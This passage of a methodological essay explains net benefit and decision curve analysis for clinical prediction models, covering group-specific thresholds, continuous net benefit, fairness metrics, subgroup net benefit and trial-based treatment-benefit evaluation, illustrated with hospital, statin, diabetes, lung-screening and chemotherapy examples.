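| 5% on both | 37.9 | 7.5 | 45.4 | 750 |
| 10% on both | 35.5 | 18.8 | 54.3 | 750 |
| 20% on both | 28.4 | 22.5 | 50.9 | 630 |
| 5% on A, 20% on B | 37.9 | 22.5 | 60.4 | 810 |

Separate cut-offs are best on either assumption, since each ward does best with its own threshold whatever the unit. But Ward A's share of the total benefit under separate cut-offs depends on the assumption. It is 63% when benefit is counted in true positives and 89% when it is counted in harms (46 × 19 − 154 = 720 of the 810).

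The unit also changes the decision if the software allows only one cut-off for everyone. Between 5% and 20%, the hospital should choose 20% if timely visits are worth the same on both wards, and 5% if needless visits do the same harm on both.

Adding up net benefit across groups therefore requires knowing how much is at stake for each one, which the threshold doesn't measure. *The continuous net benefit* gives an example of two groups with nearly the same threshold. In the first, with a threshold of 10%, the decision to give a preventive drug hardly matters. In the second, with a threshold of 11%, patients are frail and the decision is a matter of life or death. An average that weights both groups equally would be a poor guide to choosing one model for everyone, because nearly all the consequences fall on the second group. If doctors can use a different model for each group, they don't need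 to compare the stakes.

### Biopsy thresholds that rise with age

Millard and colleagues apply this to a model that decides which men should have a prostate biopsy. Compared with a younger man, an older man has fewer years of life to lose if a cancer goes undetected, a higher risk of complications, and a greater chance of being treated for a cancer that would never have harmed him. His threshold may therefore be higher, because finding a cancer benefits him less and a needless biopsy harms him more.

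Suppose the right threshold is 5% for younger men and 20% for older ones. Many combinations of benefit and harm would produce those thresholds. The table below shows some of them, in arbitrary units that are the same for both ages. The last column gives the best shared cut-off if the two groups are the same size, have the same spread of risks and get accurate scores.

| What changes with age | Younger men: benefit, harm | Older men: benefit, harm | Best shared cut-off |
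|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises, benefit stays the same | 9.5, 0.5 | 9.5, 2.4 | 13% |
| Benefit falls and harm rises by the same amount | 9.5, 0.5 | 8, 2 | 12.5% |
| Benefit falls by more than harm rises | 9.5, 0.5 | 4, 1 | 10% |
| Benefit falls, harm stays the same | 9.5, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 | 8% |

Averaging net benefit across ages is correct only in the first row, where a true positive is worth the same to everyone. Millard and colleagues reject that assumption here because older men have fewer years to lose. Averaging regret, as the Brier score does, is correct only in the second row, which would apply if each additional year of age reduced the benefit by a constant amount and increased the harm by the same amount. Millard and colleagues consider this possible but perhaps too simple, because the cancers that screening finds tend to be more aggressive in older men, which would raise the benefit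 of finding them.

The third row is probably the most realistic of the four, because a man's remaining years of life fall steeply with age, while the harm of a biopsy changes less. No standard score fits that row, so an analyst would have to estimate the benefit and harm at each age. But Millard and colleagues find very limited evidence on the benefits and harms of PSA screening for men of 50 and younger and for men of 70 and older, the ages at which the thresholds should differ most.

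### The continuous net benefit

*The continuous net benefit*, first released as a preprint in December 2024, offers a general way to combine thresholds. Its first example is a doctor who uses one cardiovascular risk model to decide both whether to prescribe statins and whether to enrol a patient in a lifestyle programme. The two net benefits can't be added directly because their units differ: people correctly given statins and people correctly enrolled. If the programme prevents half as many cardiovascular events as statins do, the combined score is the net benefit for statins plus half the net benefit for the programme.

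The method extends this sum to a continuum of actions, from advice and more frequent checks to drugs, each with its own threshold t. Let B(t) be the benefit of a true positive and H(t) the harm of a false positive for the action with threshold t, and let TP(t) and FP(t) be the true and false positives per person. The score is

continuous NB = ∫ ω(t) × [TP(t)/t − FP(t)/(1 − t)] dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

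with ω(t) = 1/(1/B(t) + 1/H(t))

The term in square brackets is ordinary net benefit divided by t. Since t = H(t)/(B(t) + H(t)), dividing ω(t) by t gives B(t), and the formula becomes

continuous NB = ∫ B(t) × NB(t) dt

The analyst multiplies the net benefit at each threshold t by B(t), the value of a true positive at that threshold, to put all the net benefits in the same unit. The analyst then scales these weights so that B(t) integrates to one, which expresses the result in true positives again. When the thresholds differ between patients rather than between actions, the weights also include the share of people with each threshold.

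Suppose a needless visit does equal harm on both wards. If that harm counts as 1, a true positive is worth 19 on Ward A and 4 on Ward B, or 11.5 on average. Separate cut-offs give a total of 810 per 1,000 patients. Dividing by 11.5 gives about 70 per 1,000, a score of 0.070. The alarm is then worth as much as 70 timely visits of average value per 1,000 patients, with no needless ones.

*The continuous net benefit* calls ω(t) the "importance" of a threshold, which depends mostly on the smaller of benefit and harm. In preventing cardiovascular disease, the paper estimates that a true positive would gain 5 to 15 years of healthy life and a false positive would lose 0.1 to 1, so importance depends mainly on the harm. If the benefit is constant, the rise in ω(t) with greater harm only cancels the division by t inside the brackets, so every threshold's net benefit has the same weight and riskier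 treatments don't count for more.

The paper tests the method on data from the Framingham Heart Study with four ways of identifying people at high risk of a cardiovascular event within ten years. The first is a full regression model, and the second is the same model reporting only "high" or "low" risk. The third is a regression with fewer predictors, and the fourth flags anyone with at least one of four risk markers. The table gives their scores in true positives per 100 people. Scores can be compared only within a column, because different columns use different units.

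| Method | Statins, threshold 10% for everyone | Lifestyle advice and monitoring, thresholds mostly just below 10% | Statins, thresholds vary between patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 7.7 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Full model, high or low only | 7.7 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Model with fewer predictors | 6.5 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Any of four risk markers | 6.7 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

For the middle column, the researchers consulted a clinician and gave ω(t) the shape of the left half of a bell curve that peaks at 10% and has a standard deviation of two percentage points. They reasoned that advice becomes more aggressive and riskier as a patient approaches the threshold for statins, while the benefit of a true positive hardly changes. A constant benefit would only double ω(t) between 5% and 10%, but their curve raises it about 23-fold, which makes sense only if far more decisions are made near 10% than near 5%. The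 weighting also helps explain why reporting only "high" or "low" loses so little, because the two-category version matches the full model at 10% and most of the weight is near 10%.

In the last column, the thresholds average 12%, and patients differ in how much statins help them but not in how much a needless prescription harms them. The full model again ranks first, as it does with a single threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the new score largely agreed with simpler ones in both examples, partly because the methods' order hardly changed over the relevant range of thresholds. The examples therefore show how to calculate the score, but not a case where it would change anyone's choice of model. Models whose curves cross, or a wider range of thresholds, would be a better test.

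In the preprint's supplement, *The continuous net benefit* states two further assumptions for the version that covers patients with different thresholds. The first is that a person's threshold is unrelated to how well the model works for that person. Otherwise, the whole population's counts of true and false positives would be wrong for people with a given threshold. The biopsy example probably violates this assumption, because older men differ from younger ones in PSA levels and cancer risk as well as in threshold. The second is that everyone with the same threshold has the same benefit and harm. Two patients with a threshold of 10% would violate it if one faced a trivial decision and the other a grave one. The version for a continuum of actions instead requires that the effects of the actions are additive, or that the analyst counts only what each action adds to the others.

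### Separate curves, weights or individual choices

Researchers can draw a decision curve for each group and read it at that group's threshold. This requires no judgement about whose stakes are larger. However, each curve uses data from fewer patients, and the best model may differ between groups. Doctors can use a different model for each group only if they can tell which group a patient belongs to when the alarm goes off. The preprint recommends its combined score mainly for cases where they can't tell, or where there is no clear boundary between one decision and the next.

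Weighting the groups gives a single answer, but someone has to put a value on each group's outcomes. With weights of 19 and 4, a new model that reached one more patient on Ward A and four fewer on Ward B would count as an improvement, because the gain of 19 exceeds the loss of 16, though staff and patients on Ward B might disagree. If the weights are years of life, as in the biopsy example, older people's missed cancers count for less. Adding up unweighted net benefit also puts a value on each group's outcomes, because it treats every true positive as equal. Fairness criteria and subgroup net benefit address the separate question of whether a given split of the benefit is fair.

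Patients can also choose for themselves. NICE notes that some men may decline referral to avoid invasive tests and treatment that might not help them, and in *Suspected cancer* (2015) it tells professionals to consider each patient's needs, preferences and values. This approach accounts for individual differences that a group average misses. It suits decisions that leave time for a conversation, but a response team can't have one with a patient who is deteriorating. The doctor also needs to see the estimated risk, so the approach fails if the software shows only an alert. Developers still have to choose a model before they know what the patients prefer.

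Setting cut-offs by race, sex or age also raises legal objections. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 1995) forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban in 1991, with no exception for cut-offs that would improve the accuracy or consequences of hiring decisions.

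The American rule for health care is less absolute. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* forbids discrimination through such tools on grounds that also include age and disability. Hospitals and others covered by the rule must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule doesn't ban these inputs, and HHS, the federal health department, explains in its guidance that the rule doesn't prescribe how to identify the risks. In 2025 a court struck down the parts of the wider regulation that covered gender identity, but the rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). A hospital with an age-specific cut-off would therefore do well to record the evidence that benefit or harm differs with age.

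British public authorities must have "due regard" to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity, but the law doesn't specify how they should analyse a policy's effects. The *Equality impact assessment* says that men over 61 may see the upper age limit for BRCA2 screening as unfair because diagnoses peak between 75 and 79, but that screening older men could do more harm than good. Prostate Cancer UK's *Navigating NICE NG12 and PCRMP guidelines on PSA testing* warns that areas apply the age-specific PSA cut-offs differently, which could create inequalities, particularly for older men.

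Even where the law allows such thresholds, a trait can be a poor proxy for the reason behind them. The assessment describes "Black men" as a socially defined and genetically varied group whose risk depends on both ancestry and social conditions, so one threshold for the whole group would be wrong for many of its members. Using a group's average preference is even harder to defend, because clinicians can ask each patient what he prefers. Where the reason is medical, a hospital can often base the threshold directly on it, using factors such as liver disease, bleeding risk or life expectancy. A frail man of 60 and a fit man of 75 would then each get a threshold that suits him. Groups differ in these factors, so their average thresholds would still differ, but two patients with the same medical prospects and preferences would get the same threshold.

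## Comparing net benefit between groups

A hospital may compare decision curves for different patient groups to see whether the alarm works better for one group than another. Ordinary net benefit is poorly suited to this comparison because its scale depends on how common the outcome is in each group.

Suppose 500 of the hospital's 1,000 patients come from poorer districts and 500 from richer ones. The model is calibrated in both groups. A visit does the same good and the same harm in both, so the threshold is 10% for everyone.

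| At a cut-off of 10% | Poorer districts | Richer districts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate without a visit | 68 (13.6%) | 32 (6.4%) |
| Patients visited | 176 (35%) | 74 (15%) |
| True positives | 57 | 23 |
| False positives | 119 | 51 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 28% | 11% |
| Positive predictive value | 32% | 31% |
| Net benefit | 0.088 | 0.035 |
| Standardized net benefit | 64% | 54% |

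Net benefit in a group can't exceed the prevalence there, so even a perfect model would score only 0.064 among patients from richer districts. The alarm scores higher than that among patients from poorer districts, even though it is imperfect. Its net benefit is less than half as high in the richer group, but that doesn't by itself show that the alarm works less well for those patients.

The zero point is just as misleading. If the hospital switches the alarm off, net benefit is zero in both groups, although 68 patients deteriorate in one and 32 in the other. The burden of untreated outcomes cancels out of any comparison within a single group, but not out of comparisons between groups.

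Dividing net benefit by prevalence gives both groups a maximum of 100%. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) uses this standardized net benefit to compare groups of patients at risk of prolonged opioid use. But prevalence still affects the result. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 81% in both groups would have a standardized net benefit of 67% in the poorer group and 49% in the richer one, because the richer group has more false positives for each case. Standardizing also leaves treat none at zero at every threshold, and treat all still crosses zero at the group's prevalence. In the opioid study, the model was useful at higher thresholds for patients who had already taken opioids. Prolonged use was more common among them, so we should expect some of that shift even if the model works equally well for everyone.

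### One threshold and unequal error rates

The expected value of a visit depends only on the patient's risk and the threshold, not on their district. So if the scores are accurate in both groups and the stakes are equal, a cut-off of 10% gives each group its highest possible net benefit.

Yet the team reaches 84% of the deteriorating patients from poorer districts and only 72% of those from richer ones. It also makes needless visits to 28% of the stable patients in the poorer group, compared with 11% in the richer group. Both differences arise because more patients from poorer districts have risks above 10%, including many who turn out not to deteriorate. Two widely used fairness criteria would count these differences against the alarm:

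- Equalized odds requires the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in every group.
- Demographic parity requires the system to flag the same share of every group.

In this example, equalized odds and demographic parity each make at least one group worse off without making either group better off. Both still have advantages. Equalized odds gives patients who will deteriorate the same chance of a visit wherever they live. Evaluators can check demographic parity without knowing who deteriorated, which helps if nobody trusts the records.

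To achieve demographic parity, the hospital could visit 124 patients in each group. In the poorer group it would drop the 52 patients whose risks are closest to 10%, about seven of whom deteriorate. In the richer group it would add 50 patients with risks between 5% and 10%, four of whom deteriorate. If nine needless visits are as bad as one missed case, the poorer group loses the equivalent of 2.0 true positives and the richer group 1.1.

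To achieve equalized odds, the hospital could raise the richer group's sensitivity and false positive rate to match the poorer group's, at 84% and 28%. The team would make 78 more needless visits to reach about four more patients, and it would have to choose some of those patients at random. The richer group's benefit would fall from the equivalent of 17.3 true positives to 12.5 and the poorer group would gain nothing, which critics call levelling down.

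### A test on statin decisions

Pfohl and colleagues tested whether training a model to be fair in these ways helps anyone. In their statin study, they compared groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity, combinations of these, and four diseases: type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and chronic kidney disease. The estimated ten-year incidence of cardiovascular events was 8.3% among Asian patients, 13.6% among Black patients and 25.3% among patients with kidney disease.

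The baseline was one model trained in the ordinary way on everyone. The researchers compared it with

- a separate model for each group;
- models penalized for differences between groups in AUC or log loss;
- models trained to improve the result in whichever group had the worst AUC or log loss;
- models penalized for violating equalized odds, at five strengths of penalty.

The ordinary model usually had the highest AUC in every group. Separate models for each group came close in the larger groups, where they had enough data. Models trained to equalize the AUC or log loss, or to improve the worst result across groups, didn't raise the AUC for any group and typically lowered it substantially. When each model used a cut-off corrected for miscalibration, none had a higher net benefit than the ordinary model in any group.

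The ordinary model clearly violated equalized odds. Its sensitivity and false positive rate were highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, reflecting how often each group had cardiovascular events. Strong penalties made the rates nearly equal, but pulled everyone's score towards the average and reduced net benefit in every group. Weak penalties did little harm and slightly improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk.

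Correcting the cut-offs recovered most of the lost net benefit, but it also brought back the differences in error rates, which ended up about as large as the ordinary model's or larger. In these data, the researchers could have equal error rates or the net benefit of accurate decisions, but not both.

The dataset is large, but the researchers did not observe a full ten years for about 82% of the patients, who started taking statins, left the insurer or died first. To compensate, the researchers gave more weight to similar patients whom they could follow. This works only if, among patients with similar records, those who drop out have the same risk as those who stay. If people in one group tend to lose their insurance when they fall ill, the estimates for that group will be wrong, and changing the training method would not reveal the error.

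### When one threshold is not enough

Pfohl and colleagues restrict their conclusion to outcomes that are measured equally well in every group and to decisions without a capacity limit. The argument for using one threshold for all groups also depends on calibration within each group and on equal stakes across groups. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

A mismeasured outcome is the hardest failure to detect. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case, which Obermeyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019. An American model was meant to predict patients' future health needs, but its developers used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them at the same level of illness, and the model underestimated their needs.

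Suppose staff in the hospital example record only three quarters of the deteriorations among patients from poorer districts. A model trained on those records gives a patient with a true risk of 12% a score of 9%, which is below the 10% cut-off, so the team does not visit. For this group, a score of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 13.3%. The calibration plot looks perfect and net benefit does not show the problem either, because both are calculated from the same incomplete records.

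Equalized odds may also miss the error, because it uses the same records. Matos and colleagues suggest that a measure that ignores recorded outcomes, such as demographic parity, might have exposed the cost model's bias before deployment. But groups with different needs should be flagged at different rates, so a gap is a reason to investigate, not proof of bias. Pfohl and colleagues recommend checking calibration against another measure of the outcome that doesn't have the same error, as Obermeyer's team did. This is more conclusive, but the hospital needs to have such a measure. Heart attacks and strokes usually bring people to hospital, so the statin study's outcome is probably less distorted than cost. Patients with poor access to care may still have fewer diagnoses on record.

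Capacity limits cause a different problem. If the team can make only 60 visits and goes to the patients at highest risk, 44 visits go to the poorer group and 16 to the richer one. Compared with what they would gain if there were enough staff, the poorer group loses the equivalent of 17.6 true positives and the richer group loses 8.0. The poorer group loses more than twice as much even though patients with the same risk get the same treatment. Pfohl and colleagues accept that such differences are likely, and think the people affected should have a say in how to resolve them.

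A model can also be calibrated within a group and still be useless for it. Suppose the model had no useful information about patients from richer districts and gave all of them the group's average risk of 6.4%. These scores would be calibrated, but at a cut-off of 10% the team would visit nobody in the group, so its net benefit would fall from 0.035 to zero and its sensitivity from 72% to zero. A difference in error rates can therefore mean that the model works badly for one group, though it can also arise when the model works well for both. To tell which, the hospital has to find out whether better information about a group would raise that group's net benefit.

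Finally, the stakes may differ between groups. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) compares giving everyone cholesterol-lowering treatment with using SCORE2, a cardiovascular risk model, to choose who gets it. Using SCORE2 raises net benefit by 0.00345 among women and reduces it by 0.00160 among men. With equal numbers of women and men, the pooled result favours SCORE2, but this assumes a true positive is worth about the same in both sexes. Dividing 0.00345 by 0.00160 gives 2.16, which the paper calls the K-value. The pooled conclusion reverses if treating a man who needs it does more than 2.16 times as much good as treating a woman who needs it.

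The paper's evidence-based estimate of that ratio is 1.87, so SCORE2 still has a modestly higher net benefit than treating everyone. At a hypothetical ratio of 2.33, treating everyone would have the higher net benefit. The example illustrates the method and isn't clinical advice. The K-value is useful because calculating it doesn't require an estimate of the stakes. Anyone who is sure that the ratio is well below 2.16 can accept the pooled result.

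### Restoring the burden of untreated outcomes

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* proposes a score that does account for people who go untreated. It starts from the same average utility as ordinary net benefit. With π as the group's prevalence and NB as its net benefit, the average utility per person is

uTN − π × (uTN − uFN) + (uTP − uFN) × NB

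Ordinary net benefit drops the first two terms. The second term differs between groups, so the new score keeps it. Setting uTN to 1 and uFN to 0 makes the unit the difference between staying well and having the outcome untreated. The result is subgroup net benefit:

sNB = 1 − π + λ × NB, where λ = (uTP − uFN)/(uTN − uFN)

The first part, 1 − π, is how well off the group is if nobody gets the intervention, and the second part is what the model adds. λ is the share of the outcome's harm that the intervention removes for someone who needs it. It is 1 for a cure and 0 for a useless treatment.

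On the hospital's 100-point scale, a patient who deteriorates without a visit loses 40 points, and a timely visit restores 9 of them, so λ is 9/40, or 0.225.

| | Poorer districts | Richer districts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary net benefit | 0.088 | 0.035 | |
| Subgroup net benefit, alarm off | 0.864 | 0.936 | 0.072 |
| Subgroup net benefit, alarm on | 0.884 | 0.944 | 0.060 |

The comparison now correctly shows that patients from poorer districts are worse off, with or without the alarm. The alarm helps both groups and narrows the gap between them by about a sixth.

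Few hospitals have utilities available, so the researchers suggest estimating λ from trials. They choose an event that happens only to people with the outcome, such as death from lung cancer, and set λ to the proportion of those events that the treatment prevents. They use this relative risk reduction to represent all the treatment's effects. It gives the right λ if the treatment reduces the outcome's other harms by the same proportion on average.

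A population's net benefit is the average of its groups' net benefits, weighted by group size. Without a capacity limit, a hospital can therefore maximize net benefit for both the whole population and the worst-off group by choosing the best model for each group. These aims can conflict only when giving a place to one group takes it from another.

### Diabetes prevention and lung screening

The researchers applied the score to two decisions using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The first was whether to refer people to a lifestyle programme that helps prevent type 2 diabetes. Of the 477,558 participants, 94% were white, and the rest included 10,303 Asian and 7,476 Black participants. The threshold was a 15% risk of developing diabetes within five years, and λ was 0.58 because a lifestyle programme had cut new cases by 58% in a trial.

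The table shows subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people, using a logistic regression that included ethnicity as a predictor.

| Group | Diabetes within five years | No referrals | Referrals guided by the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6.2% | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 4.3% | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 3.2% | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 2.0% | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The gap in net benefit between white and Asian participants narrowed by 48 per 10,000 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66), from 421 to 373. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian, Black and other groups. For Asian participants, that model's net benefit was 32 per 10,000 lower (16 to 49), so more than half of their gain came from including ethnicity. Training a separate model for each group did about as well as training one model that included ethnicity.

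Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, but it made both groups worse off because most referrals were unnecessary. The gap narrowed only because the white group, which had fewer cases, lost more. A smaller gap alone is therefore not evidence that anyone benefited.

Narrowing the gap isn't strong evidence that a model works well for the worse-off group either. The gain in each row of the table is λ times ordinary net benefit, and the maximum gain is higher for groups with more cases. The model without ethnicity underestimated Asian participants' risk but still gained them about 23 per 10,000, so it probably narrowed the gap too. Its fault shows up only when it is compared with the better model.

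Under the formula, even a perfect model would gain each group only λ times its prevalence, which would leave 42% of the original gap, or 177 per 10,000. Only a more effective programme or fewer cases to begin with could remove the rest.

The second decision was whom to invite for a lung scan. The study divided 480,488 people into fifths by the deprivation of the area where they lived. The threshold was a 1.5% risk of lung cancer within six years, and λ, an estimate of how far screening reduces deaths from the disease, was 0.20. Without screening, subgroup net benefit per 10,000 was 9,975 in the least deprived fifth and 9,933 in the most deprived. Using the model added 5.0 (4.2 to 5.8) in the most deprived fifth and 2.1 (1.6 to 2.6) in the next, and narrowed the gap between the least and most deprived fifths from 42 to 38. Including deprivation in the model made no meaningful difference here.

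At the 1.5% threshold, the model selected just under 5% of people. The researchers then capped scans at 3% and at 1% of the population, and tried combinations of two cut-offs, one for the most deprived fifth and one for everyone else. They kept only the combinations where increasing either total benefit or benefit in the most deprived fifth would have reduced the other. Across these combinations, total benefit varied by 0.8 per 10,000 with the 3% cap and 0.7 with the 1% cap, while benefit in the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 and 2.8 respectively.

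A small loss in total benefit is plausible because people just above and just below a shared cut-off have nearly the same risk, so moving the first few scans from one group to another barely changes the total. But the reported sizes are hard to reconcile. If the most deprived fifth gained 4.2 per 10,000 while the total fell by 0.8, the other four fifths would have to lose about 2 per 10,000 on average, which is more than they gain from uncapped screening. A health service would need to recalculate the size of the trade-off before relying on it.

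### How much rests on λ and the threshold

Subgroup net benefit requires one more judgement than ordinary net benefit, and the confidence intervals don't include uncertainty about it. For example, if the lifestyle programme worked half as well in routine use as in the trial, the figure of 48 per 10,000 would fall to 24 at the same threshold.

The threshold wouldn't stay the same, though. In the score's units, a false positive does harm equal to λ × t/(1 − t). With a λ of 0.58 and a threshold of 15%, that is 0.10, so the diabetes study's threshold implies that a needless referral does a tenth of the harm of a case of diabetes. That is surprisingly high for advice about diet and exercise. The lung study's figures imply that a needless scan does about 0.3% of the harm of an untreated cancer, which is more plausible. The diabetes threshold came from clinical practice, where it may partly reflect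 the number of places on the programme. If the harm were as large as the threshold implies and the programme worked half as well, the threshold should rise to 26%. If the harm were much smaller, more people should be referred and every group's gain would be different. Analysts who test a range of values should therefore change λ and t together.

Small groups make the results less precise. Only 640 Asian and 320 Black participants developed diabetes, and dividing them further by sex, age or deprivation would soon leave too few cases for a useful estimate. The researchers sensibly recommend concentrating on groups with a known history of worse health, but this would miss any group whose disadvantage nobody has yet recorded.

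Mismeasured outcomes are a more serious problem for this score than for ordinary net benefit, because prevalence enters it directly. If the hospital records only three quarters of deteriorations in the poorer group, the group's score with the alarm off rises from 0.864 to 0.898. The group appears better off because staff missed some of its deteriorations. The researchers acknowledge that the score doesn't account for differences in measurement.

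Favouring the group with the lowest score is a moral choice that the formula can inform but not justify. The score also measures disadvantage on only one outcome at a time. In a diabetes analysis, the worst-off group is the one with the most diabetes, even if another group has shorter lives and more of every other disease. A health service that gave priority to the lowest-scoring group in each programme could keep passing over a group that was never the worst off in any of them. Comparing scores assumes that an untreated case is equally bad in every group, which is doubtful if one group develops the disease much younger.

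### Reception since 2024

*Epidemiology* published the subgroup net benefit paper in December 2025, and a summary from the THIS Institute recommends that developers routinely report subgroup net benefit. Matos and colleagues support it more cautiously in their review. They found 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies, and only subgroup net benefit measured clinical utility. They recommend it when the benefit of interest is keeping people free of the outcome, and call for more testing of how it behaves.

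They advise against equalized odds, mainly because combining two error rates makes the result hard to interpret, and suggest reporting the two rates separately. They would use demographic parity with caution, when the groups aren't expected to differ in risk. They generally prefer setting a minimum acceptable standard for every group over requiring equal performance, since a numerical gap between groups isn't always clinically important. For example, a gap between AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical consequences from a gap between 0.70 and 0.60.

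Net benefit provides one such minimum, because a model should be no worse than treat all or treat none in any group. The hospital's alarm passes at a threshold of 10%, because the rate of deterioration in each group is above 10% among flagged patients and below it among the rest. About a third of flagged patients deteriorate in each group, compared with 3.4% of unflagged patients in the poorer group and 2.1% in the richer one. But at a 15% threshold, the diabetes model without ethnicity would also pass among Asian participants, since it was better than referring nobody, and referring everyone would have done more harm than good. A developer would have to compare it with the best model available for that group to discover that Asian participants were losing more than half of the benefit they could have had.

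## When high risk does not mean high benefit from the action

Net benefit gives every true positive the same credit and false positives none. For statins, *The continuous net benefit* defines a true positive as a person who gets the drug and would have had a cardiovascular event without it. That person counts even if the drug doesn't prevent the event. A decision curve therefore measures how well a model predicts the outcome, and the analyst has to assume that acting does the same average good at every level of risk. In the hospital example, the 80 timely visits count as 80 units of benefit, and the curve would look the same even if the response team achieved nothing.

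### When risk is a good guide to benefit

The assumption causes little error if the action cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. Let p be a person's risk without the action, r the proportion by which the action reduces it, and h the harm of the action, measured in units of the harm of one event. Acting lowers the risk by r × p, so people at higher risk gain more. Acting is worthwhile if r × p > h, or equivalently if p > h/r. A single risk threshold, t = h/r, is therefore the right rule.

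The same reasoning works for a whole population. If a model flags a share s of people, and PPV is the event rate they would have without the action, then acting on the flags prevents s × r × PPV events per person. It does harm equal to s × h, or s × r × t. The difference is

net events prevented = r × s × (PPV − t)

Hoessly's form of ordinary net benefit is s × (PPV − t)/(1 − t), so the new score is r × (1 − t) times the old one. That multiplier is the same for every model at a given threshold, so both scores rank models in the same order. If visits prevent half of all deteriorations, the hospital's model has a score of 0.5 × 0.25 × (0.32 − 0.10) = 0.0275 at a threshold of 10%. This is as good as preventing 27.5 deteriorations per 1,000 patients with no harm from the visits.

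Pfohl and colleagues made this assumption in their statin study. They used earlier estimates that each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol lowers ten-year risk by 22%, and that a moderate dose lowers LDL by 43%. At the average LDL in their data, 3.01 mmol/L, the drug reduces risk by 27.5%. A threshold of 7.5% then means a statin is worth taking if it lowers risk by at least 2.1 percentage points, or prevents at least one event for every 48 people treated. A threshold of 20% corresponds to 5.5 points, or one event for every 18 people.

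They also found almost no correlation between predicted risk and LDL, so the average proportional reduction in risk was probably similar at every level of risk. But the reduction still differs between individuals. By the same formula, a statin lowers risk by 3.8 percentage points for a person with a 20% risk and an LDL of 2 mmol/L, and by 4.1 points for a person with a 10% risk and an LDL of 5 mmol/L.

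### Helping the wrong person first

A patient at higher risk can benefit much less from a visit by the response team. Suppose one patient in the hospital has a 40% risk of deteriorating because of advanced heart failure, and a visit lowers the risk only to 38%. Another patient has a 15% risk because of an early infection, and a visit lowers it to 9%. Visiting 100 patients like the first would prevent two deteriorations, compared with six for 100 patients like the second.

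A team that ranks patients by risk would visit the first patient before the second. At a threshold of 10%, the ordinary net benefit is 0.33 true positives for the first visit and 0.06 for the second. The first visit therefore scores six times as high, even though it does only a third as much good. Better calibration wouldn't help, because both risk estimates are already correct. If a visit is worth making only when it lowers risk by at least three percentage points, the team shouldn't visit the first patient even when it has time for both.

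To rank these patients correctly, the hospital needs to estimate each patient's risk without treatment and the effect of treatment, which may itself vary with the patient's characteristics (Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues, 2021, *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials*). Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment, but a randomized trial provides similar groups of people with and without it.

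### Net benefit from trial data

Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007), in *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, adapted net benefit to such data only a year after the first decision curves. Their models predict each patient's risk twice, with and without treatment, and recommend treatment if the difference is larger than T. The score is

net benefit = decrease in event rate − treatment rate × T

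T is the smallest reduction in risk for which a patient would accept the treatment. It equals the harm of the treatment divided by the harm of the event, so it corresponds to h above. If the relative risk reduction r is constant, T = r × t, where t is the ordinary risk threshold. Confusing T with t can be a serious mistake. If chemotherapy cuts risk by about a fifth, a patient who requires a reduction of five percentage points has a risk threshold of about 24%, not 5%.

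The analyst finds the event rate under a model's recommendations by keeping only the trial patients whose random assignment matched the model's recommendation. Vickers and colleagues applied this method to pooled trials of chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer, where the event was recurrence or death within five years. At a T of 5%, the patients fall into four groups.

| | Events with chemotherapy | Events without it | Reduction |
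|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends chemotherapy | 343 of 889 (38.6%) | 429 of 833 (51.5%) | 12.9 points |
| Model recommends against it | 129 of 585 (22.1%) | 139 of 564 (24.6%) | 2.6 points |

The matching patients are the 889 who had chemotherapy as recommended and the 564 who went without it as recommended. Together they had 482 events, a rate of 33.2%, compared with 40.7% among all patients who had no chemotherapy. The decrease is 7.5 points and 61.2% of the matching patients had treatment, so the model's net benefit is 0.075 − 0.612 × 0.05 = 0.044. Treating everyone lowers the event rate by 8.6 points and has a net benefit of 0.086 − 0.05 = 0.036. Dividing the difference of 0.008 by T shows that using the model is equivalent to sparing 16 of every 100 patients chemotherapy without any additional events. (The method needs treatment groups of roughly equal size. Otherwise the analyst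 has to reweight the matching patients.)

The table shows that the patients the model would spare from chemotherapy gain little from it, which an ordinary decision curve can't show. But the estimate of 2.6 points is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about −2 to 7.5 points, so it includes gains large enough that a patient with a T of 5% would want chemotherapy. The trial group had also developed the model from the pooled trials, which tends to make results too optimistic.

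The model was better than treating all patients or none only when T was between 4% and 10%. For patients who would accept chemotherapy for a two-point reduction in risk, using the model instead of treating everyone was equivalent to one additional recurrence or death per 143 patients. For those who required a 12.5-point reduction, using the model was worse than treating no one. In a survey of breast cancer patients that Vickers and colleagues cite, half would accept chemotherapy for a reduction of less than five points and a quarter required more than ten. Many patients may therefore fall outside the range where the model is useful.

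*Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* proposes separate measures of whether a model ranks patients correctly by benefit, whether it predicts the size of the benefit accurately, and whether it identifies the patients whose benefit exceeds a given threshold. A model could rank patients correctly and still recommend treatment to the wrong people if it exaggerated every benefit.

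### Reminders for student aid

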